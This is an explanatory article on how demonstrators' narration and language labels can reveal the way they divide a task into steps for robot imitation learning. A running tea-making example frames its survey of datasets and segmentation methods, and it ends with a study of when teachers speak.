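# Narration and Language Labels as Evidence of How Demonstrators Divide a Task

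## Using a demonstrator's words to divide a task into steps

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, teaches a robot or another machine by example. A person, the *demonstrator*, performs a task, often by steering the robot's arms by remote control, while cameras and sensors record the scene and the movements. In simulation, a program sometimes takes the person's place. The recording is called a *demonstration*. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the recording. A policy is a program that takes in the current observation and outputs the next action.

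Most tasks worth teaching have parts. To cook an egg, someone has to find the egg, pick it up and find a stove. Each intermediate result is a *subgoal*, and a division of the whole task into ordered steps, each with its own subgoal, is a *task decomposition*. Steps can contain smaller steps. A decomposition divides the recording into *segments*, one per step, and the moment when one segment ends and the next begins is a *boundary*.

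A raw recording is a stream of images and joint positions with no steps marked. One obvious source for the steps is what the demonstrator says, during the work or afterwards. A learner can use these words to help decide where one step ends, and also to find out what the step was for, which is harder to see on video.

### Why a learner wants steps

A robot can reuse a step it has learned as a unit in tasks that nobody demonstrated. *MimicGen* (2023), a system that generates robot training data, relies on this. It cuts a small set of human demonstrations into segments, each tied to one object, then adapts the segments and stitches them into new demonstrations for new scenes. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reuses steps through language. Physical Intelligence's robot model learned from segments labeled with short texts such as "open the fridge door". A person could then talk the robot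 through a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. Training on a record of that coaching could then teach the model to generate the instructions itself.

Steps also help a robot keep its place in a long task. A common design splits the policy into two parts. In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) call these the *controller*, which names the next step, and the *executor*, which turns that step into movements. The executor runs until it emits a stop signal, and then the controller names another step.

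*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested such a split on four household jobs of 13 to 25 steps, with ten trials of each. The executor finished 27.5% of the trials when given the whole instruction at once and 45% when a controller gave it one step at a time. More than half of the gain came from a tomato and egg stir-fry that the executor never completed alone. The difficulty was adding salt, because salted food looks much like unsalted food and a policy that relies on the current image tends to add salt twice or not at all. The robot made milk tea successfully in five of ten trials either way, because the remaining failures came from fitting the lid and the straw. The controller also kept a memory of what the robot had already done, so the gain reflects the combined effect of steps and memory.

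A third use is correction during a task. When the controller and executor communicate in ordinary language, a bystander can briefly take the controller's place. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a system in which people called out corrections such as "move to the left" and the executor followed them. Spoken corrections raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points across the stages of three two-armed tasks, including packing a small plastic bag.

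Adding step labels to a dataset does not always improve a policy. Ji (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Stage-Information Interfaces for VLA Fine-Tuning*, trained one robot model on ten simulated tasks. Its average success rate was 57.45% with the whole-task instruction alone and 50.24% when a text naming the current step was added. Each average comes from three training runs, and the runs overlap enough that the drop may be noise, but there was no sign of a gain. One explanation Ji offers is that using a separate text for every step leaves the model with fewer examples of each.

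### Tea, divided three ways

Imagine a recording of the first 52 seconds of someone making tea.

| Seconds | What she does | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Takes a cup from the cupboard and puts it on the counter | "getting a cup" (second 1) |
| 10–16 | Picks up the kettle and carries it to the sink | "now the water" (second 10) |
| 16–34 | Fills the kettle | |
| 34–40 | Carries it back, spilling some water, and sets it on its base | |
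| 40–50 | Wipes up the spill | |
| 50–52 | Switches the kettle on | |

She may have had two goals, getting a cup onto the counter (seconds 0 to 10) and putting water on to boil (10 to 52), with the wiping as a repair on the way to the second. This is the two-goal decomposition. She might equally have gathered the cup and kettle first (0 to 16), then filled the kettle and put it back (16 to 40), then wiped the counter, then switched the kettle on. This is the gather-first decomposition. Or she may consider a dry counter part of making tea, in which case her steps were getting the cup (0 to 10), filling the kettle (10 to 40), cleaning the counter (40 to 50) and switching the kettle on (50 to 52).

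All three divisions account for the whole recording, so her movements can't show which one she was following. If she wiped the counter only to clean up a spill, a robot should wipe only after a spill, but a robot that learns wiping as a regular step of making tea may do it even when the counter is dry.

Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999), in *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, filmed three people making tea while a head-mounted camera tracked their gaze. They noted that the task divides "in many different ways" and used several levels. "Make the tea" contained goals such as "put the kettle on", which contained acts such as "fill the kettle". These acts were divided into single actions, such as lifting the kettle or removing the lid. The smallest units were easy to identify. Each action on one object lasted about three seconds, and a large eye movement usually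 marked its beginning and end. The researchers found no such marker in gaze or movement for the larger units. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that a plan is hard to infer from video, because the larger units are the ones that correspond to goals.

Other researchers have divided the same task at different points. de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel (2014), in *Everyday robotic action*, list four parts: boil water, put a tea bag in the pot, pour the water in, and pour the tea into cups. Their list does not include fetching a cup. *Toward Shared Autonomy Control Schemes for Human-Robot Systems* divides the task into single hand movements, so moving the kettle to the stove is three units (reach, move, set down).

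Algorithms that look for steps in behavior alone run into the same difficulty. At a resolution of one second, the tea recording has 51 places where a boundary could fall, so it has 2⁵¹ possible segmentations, more than two quadrillion. These algorithms commonly prefer the steps that make the recorded behavior most probable. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, point out that many segmentations do equally well by that measure, including useless ones that treat the whole task as a single step or start a new step at every instant. They add a preference for steps that describe all the demonstrations in the shortest code, which favors recurring patterns. This is a sensible way to find reusable skills, but it doesn't ensure that the steps match how the demonstrator thought of the task.

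Her two remarks help narrow down the possible decompositions. She says "Now the water" at second 10, as she reaches for the kettle, and the gather-first decomposition has no boundary there. Two remarks also fit two goals better than four steps, so on balance her words favor the two-goal decomposition, though only slightly over the clean-counter one. Many people would wipe a counter on purpose without mentioning it, and "the water" could mean a full kettle as easily as a boiling one.

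Even when narration gives only loose hints about the steps in a task, a large amount of it can be useful. *Learning to Segment Actions from Observation and Narration* (Fried, Alayrac and colleagues, 2020) trained a model on how-to videos from YouTube without labeled steps. Transcripts of what people said in the videos substantially improved the model's segmentation, as did information about the usual order of steps in each task.

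### Notation

Four symbols are enough to state the problem.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tea example |
|---|---|---|
| ξ | The demonstration, a sequence of observations and actions (o₁, a₁), …, (oₙ, aₙ) | 52 seconds of images and movements |
| z | The intended decomposition, the steps z₁, …, zₘ that guided the demonstrator | Perhaps "cup on the counter", then "water on the boil" |
| u | The utterances, each with the time at which it was spoken | "getting a cup", second 1; "now the water", second 10 |
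| b | The boundaries b₁, …, bₘ₋₁ between the segments | Second 10, if she had two goals |

The recording contains ξ and u but not z. Because b depends on z, a learner has to estimate both z and b. When steps contain smaller steps, b lists the boundaries at one chosen level.

An *alignment* assigns each utterance or step description to a stretch of the recording. Sharma and colleagues represent it by giving each action i a number αᵢ, where αᵢ = j means that action i belongs to description j. In their data, a person has listed the steps in order without marking where each begins, so the algorithm must find the boundaries. Because the steps happen in order, α either stays the same or increases by one from each action to the next.

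In the kitchen, if her two remarks name all the steps, this rule leaves only one boundary to place and reduces the two quadrillion possible segmentations to 51. But if she leaves a step unannounced, α has no value for it. The rule also does not allow a return to a step after an interruption. If the wiping counts as its own step, switching on the kettle afterwards cannot count as part of "now the water".

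### From intention to training label

*Yell At Your Robot* shows how a demonstrator's intention reaches a learning algorithm in three steps. Shi and colleagues put a microphone near the robot, and the operator named each skill before steering the robot through it. Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribed the audio, and a program synchronized the text with the robot's recorded movements. Each moment in the resulting dataset has an observation, an action and an instruction.

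The first link is between what the demonstrator intends and what they say. It fails when they do not mention a step, describe it too vaguely to identify, or describe it in a way that does not match what guided the movement.

Software then transcribes the utterance into timestamped text. It may transcribe the words incorrectly, or the timestamp may mark when the demonstrator spoke rather than when the step began.

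The last stage turns the timed text into a training segment, and it fails when the rule for placing boundaries assigns a label to movements from another step.

A simple rule for that last link is to let each label run until the next one starts. In the tea recording, this rule puts "now the water" on everything from second 10 onward, including the ten seconds with the cloth. That is defensible if she had two goals, but if a clean counter was a separate goal, the wiping is mislabeled and the policy will learn to connect it with a command about water. The rule produces the same label in both cases, so nobody can tell from the finished dataset which is true.

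Shi and colleagues recovered some of this information with two foot pedals. The operator pressed one before an ordinary instruction and the other before a correction, so the researchers could drop the stretch just before each correction, which was probably a mistake. In the kitchen, a correction pedal could have been used to mark the wiping as a repair.

### The demonstrator's plan and the observer's description

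Many of the step labels that robots now learn from did not come from the demonstrator. For *METIS* (2025), a model for robot hands, annotators watched each video, marked the first and last frame of every step, and named the movement, the hand and the object. *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026) takes step boundaries from changes in the robot's state and uses the language model GPT-4o to write the labels, which people then check. *PDRVLA* (2026) keeps any step labels that come with a dataset. If there are none, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and writes text) predicts step descriptions and boundaries from a sparse sample of frames.

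Labels like these can be accurate without revealing the demonstrator's plan. "Right hand wipes counter" is true of the tea-maker under all three decompositions. Some labels also include a purpose. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model to write, among other things, whether each segment was preparation, main manipulation or cleanup. The model would presumably label the wiping as cleanup, and it might well be right, but it would be guessing her purpose from at most ten frames, the task description and the labels of neighboring segments.

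A demonstrator's speech can provide information that is missing from video. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), people who talked while guiding a robot arm by hand described the order of the task, its goals and the errors to avoid. Video shows little or nothing of an error that the demonstrator avoids.

However, a demonstrator's words can report a plan, rather than just describe the action, only if the demonstrator had one. De Kleijn and colleagues note that people can often describe an action as a hierarchy of goals and subgoals, and that many authors have taken this to show that a hierarchy controls it. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, dispute that inference for routine tasks. They modeled such tasks with a neural network that carries context from one moment to the next and has no separate hierarchy of units for goals and subgoals.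 A later reimplementation, described in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, reproduced two 20-step ways of making tea and four 37-step ways of making coffee. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied with arguments and simulations that explicit goals do help cause behavior.

If Botvinick and Plaut are right about routine action, a practiced tea-maker who says "now the water" may be naming her movements as she notices them, as the annotators do, but with a better view. Her words could report a goal behind those movements if Cooper and Shallice are right, though she may still report it badly. Knowing who wrote a label is therefore not enough to tell whether it reports the demonstrator's plan or only describes the movements as an observer would.

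## Who supplies the words, and when

How much a label reveals about a plan also depends on what researchers asked the speaker to say, whether the speaker talked before, during or after the task, and who decided where each step begins and ends. These differences are often invisible in a finished dataset, where the label "fill kettle" looks the same whether the tea-maker said it while filling the kettle or someone else typed it months later.

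We can compare the methods by imagining that the tea-maker made exactly the same movements with a different plan in mind. If her label could have been different, it may tell us something about the plan. Otherwise, it describes only the movements or the scheme researchers used to divide them.

### Instructions given before acting

Researchers can write the instructions first and then have someone carry them out. In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smart home and chose 40 household tasks for a robot from 1,443 requests that people wrote in a survey. Each task has an instruction and a goal fixed in advance. A template generates the subtasks for each starting situation, leaving out "open the door", for instance, if the appliance door is already open. A human operator steers the robot through one successful run, and the recording comes with subtask boundaries and an instruction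 for each subtask.

The instruction is good evidence of the overall goal, because the operator accepted it and finished the job, but it is poor evidence of how the operator divided that job. In PAIR, every subtask is one skill from a fixed list applied to one target, such as picking up a plate. Setting a temperature counts as one subtask however many buttons the operator presses. An operator who thought of loading and starting a dishwasher as a single job would get the same labels as one who planned every button press.

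Pyo and colleagues also collected 220 recordings that each cover a single subtask. Each subtask's boundaries are the start and end of its recording, and the label probably names what the operator was trying to do. But the operator wasn't in the middle of a longer task, so these recordings can't show whether anyone planning one would have treated the subtask as a separate step.

Instructions can also change the performance. Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, argued that people who follow a script do the steps in sequence, whereas people in ordinary life search for things, stop to think and change their minds. For the video collection in *Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023), the Tokyo team gave 12 home cooks a one-page summary of each recipe and kept it in view during filming, so that everyone would follow a consistent procedure. If one of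 these cooks says "now the cucumber", she may be reading the next line of the recipe. She may also have adopted the recipe as her plan, but even with such a light script, her words no longer show how she would have divided the dish by herself.

### Talking during the task

The robot operators in *Yell At Your Robot* named each skill just before performing it. Ego-Exo4D covers 740 people doing skilled activities such as cooking, bike repair, dance and rock climbing. In some takes, which Grauman and colleagues call "narrate and act", the performers explained what they were doing and why, much as in a how-to video. One cook began, "So I'm going to start out by boiling some water." The cook was announcing a subgoal, and could have said something different with a different plan.

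Narrated takes make up only about 10% of the collection, because the researchers wanted most performances to run without pauses and expected people to work more slowly while explaining themselves. A narrated take is a separate performance, so its words are only indirect evidence about the same person's silent takes. The Tokyo cooks prepared their dishes both with and without narration, which gave 34 takes of each kind. A researcher could use pairs like these to check whether talking changed the order of the steps.

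In strenuous activities such as dancing and bouldering, the performers were asked to speak just before or just after the action instead. A climber who speaks beforehand is describing a plan, which can be compared with the climb that follows. Afterwards, she is recalling the climb and already knows whether it worked. In Minnesota, however, expert climbers who felt comfortable with a route could talk while climbing it. In Pennsylvania, the team used the narrated session to let musicians show how they felt about their performance, which concerns quality more than goals.

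Nobody has to mark step boundaries in this kind of speech, and the performer doesn't. Her sentences have timestamps, but "I'm going to start out by boiling some water" indicates only roughly when the step begins, and not whether it ends when she turns on the stove or when the water boils.

Ego-Exo4D also gave performers a questionnaire after the task that asked what mistakes they had made. The answers can help clarify what narration leaves open, though they aren't tied to specific times in the recording. If the tea-maker listed the spill as a mistake, that would make it more likely that the wiping was a repair and not a planned step.

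### Talking over the replay

Narrating afterwards avoids disturbing the performance. For EPIC-KITCHENS, 32 people wore a head-mounted camera in their own kitchens for at least three consecutive days. After finishing all their recordings, they watched the videos and described their actions into a voice recorder. Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2020), in *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset*, say that this narration reflects "true intention" because the people who performed the actions are the "most qualified" to label them. Damen and colleagues had already made the claim about intention when they introduced the dataset in 2018.

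That is a good reason to trust the performer about what she did. She knows whether the white powder was salt or sugar when the video doesn't show it. But the claim about intention goes further than the instructions to narrators support. Damen and colleagues asked for present-tense verb-object pairs such as "wash carrot", not for reasons, and the average phrase was 2.8 words long. The tea-maker would probably say "take cup", "fill kettle" and "wipe counter" under all three of her possible decompositions.

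The participants also wrote one sentence about the overall goal or activity in each recording, for example "cooking Indian egg curry while cleaning dishes". The dataset therefore has the performer's words for the whole session and for actions lasting a few seconds, but little for the levels in between, where the three ways of dividing the tea recording differ.

The performers chose which actions to mention, skipping some and often speaking late. Four crowdworkers (paid online annotators), not the performers, set the boundaries by watching the video and marking a start and an end for each phrase. An action had to last at least half a second and could not start before the previous action had started, but actions could overlap.

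To combine the four answers, Damen and colleagues measured how well two marked stretches A and B agree by their *intersection over union*:

IoU(A, B) = (time that A and B share) ÷ (total time that A and B cover)

They took the annotator with the highest average agreement and found the colleague whose answer was closest. If the agreement between the two was above 0.5, they merged the two stretches. Otherwise they kept the first annotator's answer. Suppose one worker marks "fill kettle" from second 16 to second 34 and another marks it from 17 to 36. They share 17 of the 20 seconds covered by either worker, so the agreement is 0.85 and the final segment runs from 16 to 36.

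This procedure works well for finding the stretch that strangers associate with a phrase. The workers located 99.9% of the narrated actions. But the procedure can't show whether the tea-maker considered carrying the kettle to the sink part of filling it, because nobody asked her.

For a later dataset, *HD-EPIC*, Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) asked participants for more detailed narration. They recorded nine people in their kitchens for 41 hours in total. Each participant spent about 50 hours on the project, including the narration. Participants paused the replay at every action and said what they had done, and also how and why "when relevant". One participant said they had switched from a brush to the rough side of a sponge because the brush had not removed the food from the pan. An observer could see the switch in the video but would have to guess the reason.

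A reason like this could show why the tea-maker wiped the counter, but most narrations don't include one. Perrett and colleagues extracted a "why" clause from 11,540 narrations, roughly a fifth of the total, and a "how" clause from 16,004. The prompt let speakers decide when a reason was relevant, so an action narrated without one may still have had a purpose. The reasons people did give are explanations after the fact, which may differ from what guided them at the time.

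HD-EPIC also let the performers draw some of the boundaries. Crowdworkers marked the short actions, which lasted two seconds on average, but the participants gave start and end times for the steps of their recipes. These steps lasted 78 seconds on average, much closer to the level at which people plan a meal. This is unusually direct evidence of how people divide a task. However, the participants supplied the written recipe, its source and any changes they had made, and when a recipe came from a website or a cookbook, the list of steps may be the recipe writer's. In that case, the performer reported when she carried out each step but may not have divided the work that way herself.

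The researchers added their own category, a "prep" period, which they paired with most steps and which covers the actions needed to get ready for the step. Fetching and washing a tomato is prep for chopping it. If a cook gathers all her ingredients first and thinks of the gathering as a separate step, this scheme would divide it among the later steps. The tea-maker's separate gathering step would disappear in the same way.

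### Descriptions by people who were not there

Asking every performer to review the footage is expensive for a very large collection. For *Ego4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) collected 3,670 hours of daily-life video from 931 people wearing cameras and had outside annotators narrate it. Two annotators independently described each clip of up to five minutes. Each first watched the clip and summarized it in one to three sentences, then watched it again, pausing to describe each thing that happened. The researchers prompted them to imagine that they were on the phone with a friend who could not see the video.

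That prompt produces detailed accounts of visible events, such as "opens the washing-machine". The annotators marked a single moment for each event, without recording when it started or ended. Two accounts help to catch errors and fill gaps, but they don't include the performer's view. The annotators also can't use events outside their five minutes, and a longer plan may depend on those events.

For one of the tasks built on the same videos, annotators wrote questions that a viewer could answer from the footage. Grauman and colleagues did not allow questions that required guessing at motives or intentions. An annotator could ask what a person left on the porch, but not why the person left it there. The rule makes sense for a test of visual memory, because the answer has to be in the video, but it also excludes the kind of information that someone trying to recover a plan would want.

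Ego-Exo4D combines descriptions by observers with the performers' own speech, so a narrated take can have several accounts of the same events. Grauman and colleagues asked annotators without special expertise to describe every action as it appeared from any camera, with one verb per sentence where possible. A typical description is "C turns on heat on the gas burner", where C is the person wearing the camera. The cook quoted earlier described similar work as boiling some water. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the cook named a result she was working toward.

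The third account comes from 52 experts, all with experience as coaches, instructors or mentors. They watched each video in full, then watched it again and paused whenever they had a comment, typically seven times a minute. The researchers encouraged them to criticize and advise, not just describe. Two to five experts commented on each video.

Experts sometimes talk about intention. One praised a basketball player for keeping his head up and added, "He already knows where he's going to go." An experienced coach may often be right about this, and is probably a better judge than an untrained annotator. But the coach is inferring the plan from the player's posture, and would have said the same of a player who looked up out of habit. Experts also judge people against good technique, so their commentary may reflect how a coach divides the skill more than how this player divided it.

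The number of steps in a label set depends heavily on the protocol. At each dataset's average rate, a 52-second recording would receive about 11 phrases from an EPIC-KITCHENS participant, 11 sentences from an Ego4D annotator and 21 narrations from an HD-EPIC participant. An outside annotator for Ego-Exo4D's cooking videos would write about 24. The tea-maker made two remarks. These figures come from different activities, so they can't be compared exactly, and none can be taken as the number of steps in someone's plan.

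### Instructions written to fit the result

Hindsight labels are further removed from the performer. In work on learning from play published in 2020, Lynch and Sermanet had people control a simulated robot with no assigned task. The operators opened drawers, pushed blocks and did whatever else occurred to them. The researchers then took short clips from the recordings and asked other people to write an instruction that each clip would fulfill.

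This is an efficient way to train a robot to follow instructions. The learner needs examples of commands paired with behavior that satisfies them, but nobody has to have given the command at the time. If the drawer ends up open, "open the drawer" is a correct label even if the operator was trying to reach a block behind it.

The same feature makes these labels weak evidence of what the demonstrator intended. The window is chosen first, and the person who writes the instruction has to find a purpose that fits it. A window from second 30 to second 45 of the tea recording would begin while the kettle was filling and end halfway through the wiping. "Put the kettle back and wipe the counter" would be a reasonable instruction for it, although none of the three decompositions contains such a step.

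### Steps set by a planner or a rule

ALFRED, a benchmark that Shridhar, Thomason and colleagues published in 2020, is a special case because its demonstrator is a program. A planner works out how to complete a household task in a simulated home, and its subgoals divide the resulting video into segments. Crowdworkers watch the video with the segments marked and write an instruction for each one and a sentence about the overall goal.

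The workers were given the boundaries, so their words aren't evidence of where they would have placed them. The planner's subgoals are recorded, so the plan (z in the notation of the previous section) is known without the words. A researcher can therefore hide the boundaries from a learning algorithm, give it the instructions and the actions, and check how much of the true decomposition it recovers. But a planner isn't much like a person. It has no habits and doesn't change its plan halfway through, so an algorithm that recovers its plans may do worse on the tea-maker's.

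With human demonstrators, a fixed rule has the opposite effect, because it replaces an unknown plan with a known scheme. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 310,000 recordings of two-armed robots under human control, including 20,000 in which the robot also moves around. The researchers divide the long mobile tasks wherever the robot switches between traveling and handling objects, so all the handling between two trips becomes one subtask. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the annotations, and the researchers use some of its results as examples to guide the rest.

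If a robot made tea the way the tea-maker did, it would set the kettle on its base, wipe the counter and switch the kettle on without traveling in between. The rule would put all three actions into one subtask, whatever the operator had in mind. Gemini might mention the wiping in its description, but the wiping could not be a separate step.

The quality checks can also remove clues to the operator's plan. Inspectors looked for twelve kinds of fault, including hesitation, accidental contact and a second attempt at a grasp. Hou and colleagues marked faulty recordings to be discarded, corrected or collected again. Robots then have cleaner examples to imitate, but the dataset may lose mistakes and repairs, which show what the operator was trying to achieve when something went wrong.

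A fixed vocabulary can hide a demonstrator's plan as effectively as a fixed boundary can. For another part of Ego4D, Grauman and colleagues asked three annotators to mark the start and end of each activity and name it from a set list. The researchers had built the list by grouping similar summaries and keeping only categories with at least 50 examples, which left 110, including "use phone". A cook could get that label for checking a recipe or for answering a message, although only the message interrupts the cooking.

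Once such labels are used to train a model, they can be mistaken for facts about the demonstrator. *ActMem* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy to infer its current subtask from video of what has happened so far. During training, the model learns to reproduce the annotated description of the subtask, which the paper calls the "ground truth", the usual term for the correct answer in training data. The method works well, with an average success rate of 68.8% on four real-world tasks. But the training objective compares the model's words only with the annotation, so it can't detect whether the demonstrator divided the task differently.

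The table compares the methods by what they can show about a human demonstrator's intention. ALFRED's planner is included as the exception.

| Method | What researchers ask for | Who sets the boundaries | What the words can show about intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction before acting | A performance that fulfills the instruction | Usually the researchers, often with a template | The overall goal, but not how the performer divided it |
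| Live narration | What the performer is doing and why | Nobody, since the speech only has times | Goals and reasons as the performer states them at the time, though talking may change the performance |
| Replay narration of actions | Short phrases such as "wash carrot" | Crowdworkers | What the performer took each action to be, but seldom its purpose |
| Replay narration with reasons | What, how and why | Crowdworkers for actions, performers for recipe steps | Purposes and larger steps as the performer remembers them, possibly shaped by a written recipe |
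| Third-party label | Everything visible, or a choice from a list | Annotators, if anyone | What happened, with the plan left to inference |
| Expert commentary | Criticism and advice | Nobody, since comments only have times | An informed guess about the plan, mixed with the expert's view of good technique |
| Hindsight label | An instruction that fits a given window | Whoever cuts the window | A goal that the behavior would satisfy, whether or not the performer had it |
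| Machine-written label | A description of each segment | A rule or a model | Only what a model can infer from the recording |
| Description of a planner's steps | An instruction for each marked segment | The planner | How people word a plan that is already known |

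## What people say while teaching a robot

When a teacher says "now the water" during a demonstration, the robot gets a sound, a time and, if speech recognition works, some words. To identify a step in the task from these, a system needs a rule about what teachers talk about and when. Researchers have tried several rules, mostly with teachers who spoke as the designers hoped. Recordings of people who spoke more freely suggest that the rules will often fail.

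### Turning speech into steps

Some systems use speech without letting it affect the boundaries at all. Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues (2007), in *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments*, taught a system to lay a table with a plate, a fork and a cup. Sensors divided each demonstration wherever the user picked something up or put it down. The words helped with another problem, which is recognizing the same step in two demonstrations that follow a different order. The system compared steps A and B by the facts that held before and after each one:

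similarity(A, B) = (total weight of the facts that A and B share) ÷ (total weight of the facts found in either)

A fact here is something like "fork on place mat". A scene with three to five objects produces 250 to 300 facts, most of them irrelevant, so the system weighted them. A fact gained weight if it was common in demonstrations of this task and rare in other tasks, and gained more if the user mentioned it. The user described the placements in whole sentences, from which the system extracted seven facts over four demonstrations. By the end, the system had learned that the three objects can be placed in any order.

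Timing hardly matters in this method, because a comment counts for the whole task. But the method assumes that people mention what matters to them. Pardowitz and colleagues knew that users skip whatever seems obvious, which is one reason the system also relied on the demonstrations. A less visible problem was that the system counted two descriptions of the same arrangement as two separate facts. In the first two demonstrations the user said that the cup was west of the fork, and in the last two that the fork was east of the cup. The second fact had a low weight until the user phrased it that way.

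In *Use of speech and motion cues for bootstrapping complex action learning*, Ugur, Baraglia and colleagues used the sound of a tutor's speech but not the words. Parents who show an infant how to do something tend to pause and speak at the important moments, and the researchers wanted a robot to benefit from the same habit. Their robot, iCub, watched a tutor put an object into a container. It treated either a pause in the object's motion or a burst of speech as a sign of a subgoal, then tried to reproduce each subgoal with movements it already knew.

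In one of four reported trials, the tutor neither paused nor spoke, and the robot found no subgoals, pushed the object straight toward its final position and hit the container's wall. It succeeded in the other three, when the tutor paused along the way, when he said "up" and "down" without pausing, and when he shook the object and said "here!".

Any sound of the same energy would have worked with this method, so it doesn't matter whether the tutor's words are honest. Timing is crucial, because the robot has to look at the scene when the tutor has just reached a subgoal. An expert who knows this can say "here!" at the right moment. The tea-maker said "getting a cup" at second 1, when the cup was still in the cupboard, so a robot using this rule would record the wrong state as her subgoal. In an earlier version that detected only pauses, tutors who did not know how the robot worked needed many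 failed attempts to adapt to it. Ugur and colleagues hoped that speech would make this easier, but these four trials didn't test this, because the tutor was an expert.

Mohseni-Kabir, Li and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Learning of Hierarchy and Primitives for Complex Robot Tasks*, used the words and their timing together. A person changes the tires on a mock-up of a car and names each basic movement while doing it, for example "Screw nut on left hub stud 1". Cameras track the person's right hand and the objects. The system then looks for the movement that belongs to each name:

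1. It takes the stretch from the end of the previous remark to the start of the next one. This should contain the movement, along with parts of its neighbors.
2. It gathers all the stretches with the same name and measures, throughout each, how far the hand is from the object that the remark mentions.
3. It searches for patterns that recur in these measurements. The recurring part is probably the movement itself, because the rest depends on what came before and after.
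4. It rules out patterns that would make two different movements overlap, and keeps the combination that fits the repetitions most consistently.
5. It picks the most typical example of each movement for the robot to learn from.

Speech therefore only narrows the search for where a movement begins and ends. *SLHAP* (Mohseni-Kabir, Li and colleagues, 2017), a short summary of the system, calls narration a "very rough estimate" of these boundaries. In the tea recording, the stretch for "now the water" would begin as soon as the demonstrator finished saying "getting a cup", about eight seconds before she touched the kettle. The system could not trim those seconds using a single recording, because it would have no other recording to compare it with. It also can't separate two movements that always occur together, so it either treats them as one or asks for another demonstration.

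Nine people tested this method on eight kinds of movement. Two of the researchers judged 86% of the selected stretches usable. The system found every example of picking up or putting down a tire but only 66% of the smaller screwing and unscrewing movements. The test required each remark to come between its neighbors and to use a fixed grammar. Participants also received written descriptions of the movements and their order. The results show that rough narration can locate movements that researchers have defined, but they provide little evidence of how the participants would have divided the job themselves.

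The larger steps came from conversation. After someone picked up a nut and screwed it on, the robot might ask whether to group the two actions into a new task, and what to call it. It made these suggestions when one action produced something that the next one used, or when the same action seemed likely to be repeated on similar parts. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues tested the suggestions in an on-screen study with 32 people. The 17 who received them gave fewer commands and built task decompositions with more grouped steps than the 15 who did not.

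More grouping probably makes the steps easier to reuse. But the answers are hard to interpret as evidence of how people intended to divide the task, because the robot's questions changed how they grouped the steps. Someone who accepts a suggested grouping may not have had it in mind beforehand.

Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018), in *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, used narration to learn what a finished step looks like. People wearing cameras and microphones moved household objects around and described what they were doing, as in "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". A program cut the video between utterances. It treated the last few frames of each segment as showing the described result and the first few as not showing it. It used these pairs to train a detector to judge whether an image matches a description such as "the coke can is on top of the book".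 The detector could then supply the reward when a simulated robot practiced by trial and error.

Before this training, the detector was right 51% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. After training on 14 videos, it was right 92% of the time. When the researchers used unrelated images as the examples of failure, accuracy fell to 50%, which suggests that the improvement came from seeing the same two objects before and after the action. A robot rewarded by the detector put familiar objects into containers in 88% of trials and new objects in 50%. With correct rewards from the simulator, its success rates were 96% and 78%.

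This method depends more on what the teacher says than the other methods do. Each remark has to describe one result, and the teacher has to achieve that result before the next remark. If someone says she is placing a cup on a bottle and the cup falls off, the detector will learn the fall as the goal. It would learn a switched-on kettle as the goal of the tea-maker's "now the water", even if she had meant only a full kettle.

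### How much teachers talk, and when

Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, put no limits on what teachers could say. They analyzed data from 18 students, having lost data from two others to network problems. Each student taught a one-armed robot two tasks. One was to unlock a box, take out a wooden object, close the box and put the object on top. The other was to cut a wooden banana into three pieces. The students taught each task twice, once by guiding the robot's arm by hand and once by doing the task themselves in front of it.

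All the students knew that the robot could watch and listen. The researchers asked half of them to narrate their intentions and did not ask the other half to speak. The request made a large difference in how much the students talked. The researchers had expected both groups to talk roughly the same amount, because people tend to use extra channels of communication when a task is hard.

| Share of the time filled by speech | Guiding the arm, asked to narrate | Guiding the arm, not asked | Acting themselves, asked to narrate | Acting themselves, not asked |
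|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole demonstration | 72% | 28% | 90% | 58% |
| During subtasks | 68% | 31% | 90% | 50% |
| Between subtasks | 62% | 23% | 42% | 21% |
| During errors | 57% | 21% | Too few errors | Too few errors |
| Outside errors | 70% | 32% | Too few errors | Too few errors |

When people did the task themselves, they talked at least twice as much during subtasks as between them. When they guided the robot's arm, the difference was small and may have been due to chance. This pattern is fairly clear even though the shares for whole demonstrations sometimes exceed the shares for both of their parts, presumably because the researchers averaged them differently.

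A rule that treats the start of speech as the start of a step might work for someone making tea in front of a robot. It would work much less well for someone pushing a robot's arm around a kitchen, because that person talks at about the same rate whether or not a step is under way.

However, the researchers chose the subtasks in this study. They divided the box task into 18 movements that a robot could learn separately, such as moving toward the lid or grasping its button. A teacher who thought of "getting the lid off" as one step might speak once for several of these movements and say nothing at the boundaries between them. She might also speak in a gap between subtasks because her own next step had already begun. The figures measure how speech lined up with the researchers' subtasks, and it could have matched the teacher's own steps better or worse.

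Silence is also hard to interpret. The unprompted teachers who guided the arm varied so much that their 28% average has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Saran and colleagues noticed that people often struggled to get the arm into position and concentrated on that instead of talking. If so, narration is likely to be missing at the most difficult moments.

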